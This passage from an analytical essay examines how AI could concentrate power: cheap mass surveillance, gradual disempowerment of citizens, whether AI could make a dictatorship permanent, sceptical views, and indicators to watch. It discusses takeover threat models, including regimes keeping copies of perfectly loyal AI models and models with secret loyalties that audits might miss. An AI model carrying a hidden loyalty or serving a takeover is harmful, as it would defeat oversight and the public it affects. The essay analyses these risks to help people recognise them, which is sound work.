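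Democracies could misuse AI in the same way. Amodei suggests that the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could then work out most citizens' attitudes and loyalties. If each of 340 million Americans spoke 5,000 words a day within range of a public microphone, reading the transcripts with Muse Ember, the cheap model priced earlier, would cost about $230,000 a day. The microphones and transcription would cost far more.

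He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He recommends denying China advanced chips, banning mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and possibly giving other branches of government direct oversight of military AI. The chip policy would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check his argument carefully. Anthropic has lost government business because of his position on domestic surveillance.

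Amodei argues that a balance of power between several countries with powerful AI, a common source of reassurance, might prevent conquest but wouldn't help citizens against their own government, since the citizens would have no comparable AI. Rivalry between countries could even make repression easier to justify, as rulers could call their opponents foreign agents.

### Concentration without a coup

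A small group might also gain control while elections continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which AI has made people rich and they vote for whichever candidate offers them the most. In this future, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what everyone else believes. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the interview, Hadshar thinks this could happen without any dramatic moment when democracy ends.

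Hadshar also doubts that checks and balances designed for human speeds will keep working when leaders have vast AI workforces. If an agency's software makes 1,000 decisions a day under a policy, and a court takes six months to rule on that policy, the agency will have made about 180,000 decisions before the ruling. The court could order the agency to reconsider all of them, and AI would make that cheaper too, but some people would already have lost a job or left the country.

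This scenario is harder to test for than a coup. Wealthy people already influence policy, and voters may be content because they like their government, so neither is good evidence of it. A better test is whether voters can still get a policy that the wealthy oppose.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a reason to expect that citizens will eventually lose leverage over their governments. Governments have needed taxpayers, skilled workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even South Korea and Taiwan, when they were autocracies, invested in education, which helped turn them into democracies about two generations later. If AI did the work, fought the wars and generated the revenue, governments would have less reason to do either. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals instead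 of taxes become less accountable.

Governments rely on most people obeying laws and paying taxes voluntarily, because constant coercion would be too expensive. Cheap monitoring could reduce that dependence well before AI replaces most workers.

People who lose their jobs to AI and come to depend on the state for income would be easier to control. Suppose a woman earns $40,000 a year from a private employer and gets $4,000 from the state. If dissent would cost her the state money, and the state catches one dissenter in ten, her expected loss from dissenting is $400. If AI takes her job and the state pays her the full $44,000, her expected loss rises to $4,400, even though the state still catches only one dissenter in ten. She also has no wages to live on if the payments stop. A legal right to the income would protect her if officials couldn't withdraw it and the courts enforced it.

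Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most do no paid work and won't be called up to fight, but democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. So people can lose their economic value without losing their political influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a state's dependence on its citizens may matter more than elections. Pensioners' example can't show whether this is true, because they live in countries that still need their children's work.

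### Whether such a regime could last forever

Some forecasters say AI could make a dictatorship permanent. The table shows how the leaders Svolik counted lost power and what cheap monitoring might change.

| How the leader fell | Number | What monitoring might change |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | Plots become harder to organise |
| Popular uprising | 32 | Police find organisers earlier and protesters afterwards |
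| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | Much the same, unless allies also want reform |
| Assassination | 20 | Groups are easier to detect than lone attackers |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Very little |

The count covers leaders rather than regimes, and a regime often survives when one general replaces another. Still, the count suggests that monitoring insiders could protect a dictator more than monitoring everyone else would.

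The table has no row for economic failure because it usually works through the factors already listed. Unpaid soldiers may stop obeying and hungry people may protest, as Iranians did in 2025 despite the government's cameras. A state can use monitoring to find protesters, but that doesn't help it pay its soldiers. AI might solve that problem indirectly, if it made the state rich or let it do without soldiers.

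Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that AI could keep a totalitarian regime going past moments of weakness such as a dictator's death. But in *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. AI can't improve much on that figure, though it might prevent the gradual change in a regime's aims after its founder dies.

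*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a regime might use AI to stay in power. Human supporters can lose faith, but a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. A world government would also have no foreign rivals to defeat it.

As long as the regime has rivals, both keeping its old model and replacing it are risky. Foreign armies with newer models may overtake the regime if it doesn't upgrade, but if it does, whoever builds the new model could change its loyalties. An unchanging model might also have trouble with events its makers never imagined, such as two heirs who both claim to speak for the dead founder.

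Greatly reducing the risk of collapse wouldn't make a regime permanent. A regime with a 5 percent chance of falling each year lasts 20 years on average. If AI removed four fifths of that risk, the average would rise to 100 years, longer than most people live, but the regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years would be only about one in 23,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to keep the yearly risk below 0.07 percent, which means nearly eliminating every cause of collapse.

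One of the few published probabilities predates modern AI. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He based this estimate on personal judgment rather than data.

### Reasons to doubt the forecasts

A state that replaced its officials and soldiers with AI would have to reorganise thousands of offices as well as buy software. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to improve quickly but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They see existing institutions as important for stability but in need of serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which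 compares AI to electricity and the internet.

Russia's difficulty in connecting its cameras to AI fits this view. But the slowness of institutions is less reassuring if a takeover needs only a few automated battalions. An army could also automate a new drone unit much faster than it could reform its payroll office.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If the opposition, the courts and the press can use models nearly as good as the president's, they can check his legal arguments and look for weaknesses in his security. Wide access would do less to offset his other advantages, such as control of the army and access to tax records.

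Rivalry among AI suppliers has similar limits. It protects against secret loyalty, because an army can have one company's model inspect another's and can avoid depending on either. It protects less well against a government that openly wants loyal AI, because the government can keep asking companies until one agrees. If each of nine suppliers independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, there would be only a 13 percent chance that all nine refused.

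In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to the idea of an all-powerful AI state. They describe large models as a way of organising relationships between people, like markets and bureaucracies, and expect the results to be messy. On this view, a ruler who replaced his ministries with AI would still have a bureaucracy. Its models would depend on records that somebody had an interest in distorting, and would have to apply vague orders to cases the ruler hadn't thought about. These problems may well make his government incompetent, but incompetent governments can still be very repressive.

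*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A regime can make officials obey by threatening their families, but threats don't work on software, and any loyalty it shows is only simulated. Automation would also leave many citizens unemployed and resentful. The paper is right about threats, but a regime can retrain or delete a disobedient model more easily than it can replace a general. Simulated loyalty would also be good enough for a ruler if it never failed. The argument is strongest if AI developers can't reliably control their models, because a ruler would then have armed AI guards that nobody understood.

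### Signs to watch for

The best early evidence on these forecasts would be who can refuse an order. The forecasts would look more likely if one person could send armed drones into action inside a country without another officer's consent, or if a government bought AI that put a leader's instructions above the law. The risk of a sudden takeover would be lower if armies kept requiring several people to approve such orders and governments published the rules their AI follows.

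Another useful measure is the gap between the best AI inside a company or government and the best AI anyone can buy. A gap of a few months would support Kapoor and colleagues' expectation of wide access, while a gap of several years would make exclusive access a serious danger. Outsiders would struggle to measure the gap if companies kept their best models secret. Finding a hidden loyalty in a widely used model would be strong evidence for that part of the forecast, but an audit that found none would be only weak evidence against it.

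Changes in a country's surveillance may be a better guide to whether power is concentrating than whether the country counts as a democracy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that authoritarian practices, such as expanding surveillance, also occur outside authoritarian states, and that AI can make them cheaper and hide who is responsible. Merging tax, health and police databases while closing the offices that inspect them would be a worrying sign in any country. If a court ordered the government to separate the databases and it complied, that would be good evidence that institutions still limit its power.

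In autocracies, budgets could show whether AI is replacing police and soldiers. If a government cut its police, army and welfare spending at the same time and unrest did not rise, AI would probably be doing some of the work that security forces and benefits used to do. If it bought monitoring software but kept hiring police, as most governments may do for years, sceptics would seem to be right that the change is slow.

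Coups should also become rarer where rulers monitor their officers closely. If 20 such states would normally each have a 3 percent chance of a coup attempt every year, five years without an attempt in any of them would happen by luck only about 5 percent of the time. Researchers would need to compare these states with similar ones that monitor less, because coups might be declining everywhere. They would also miss some plots, since a ruler who catches the plotters early may never disclose the plot.
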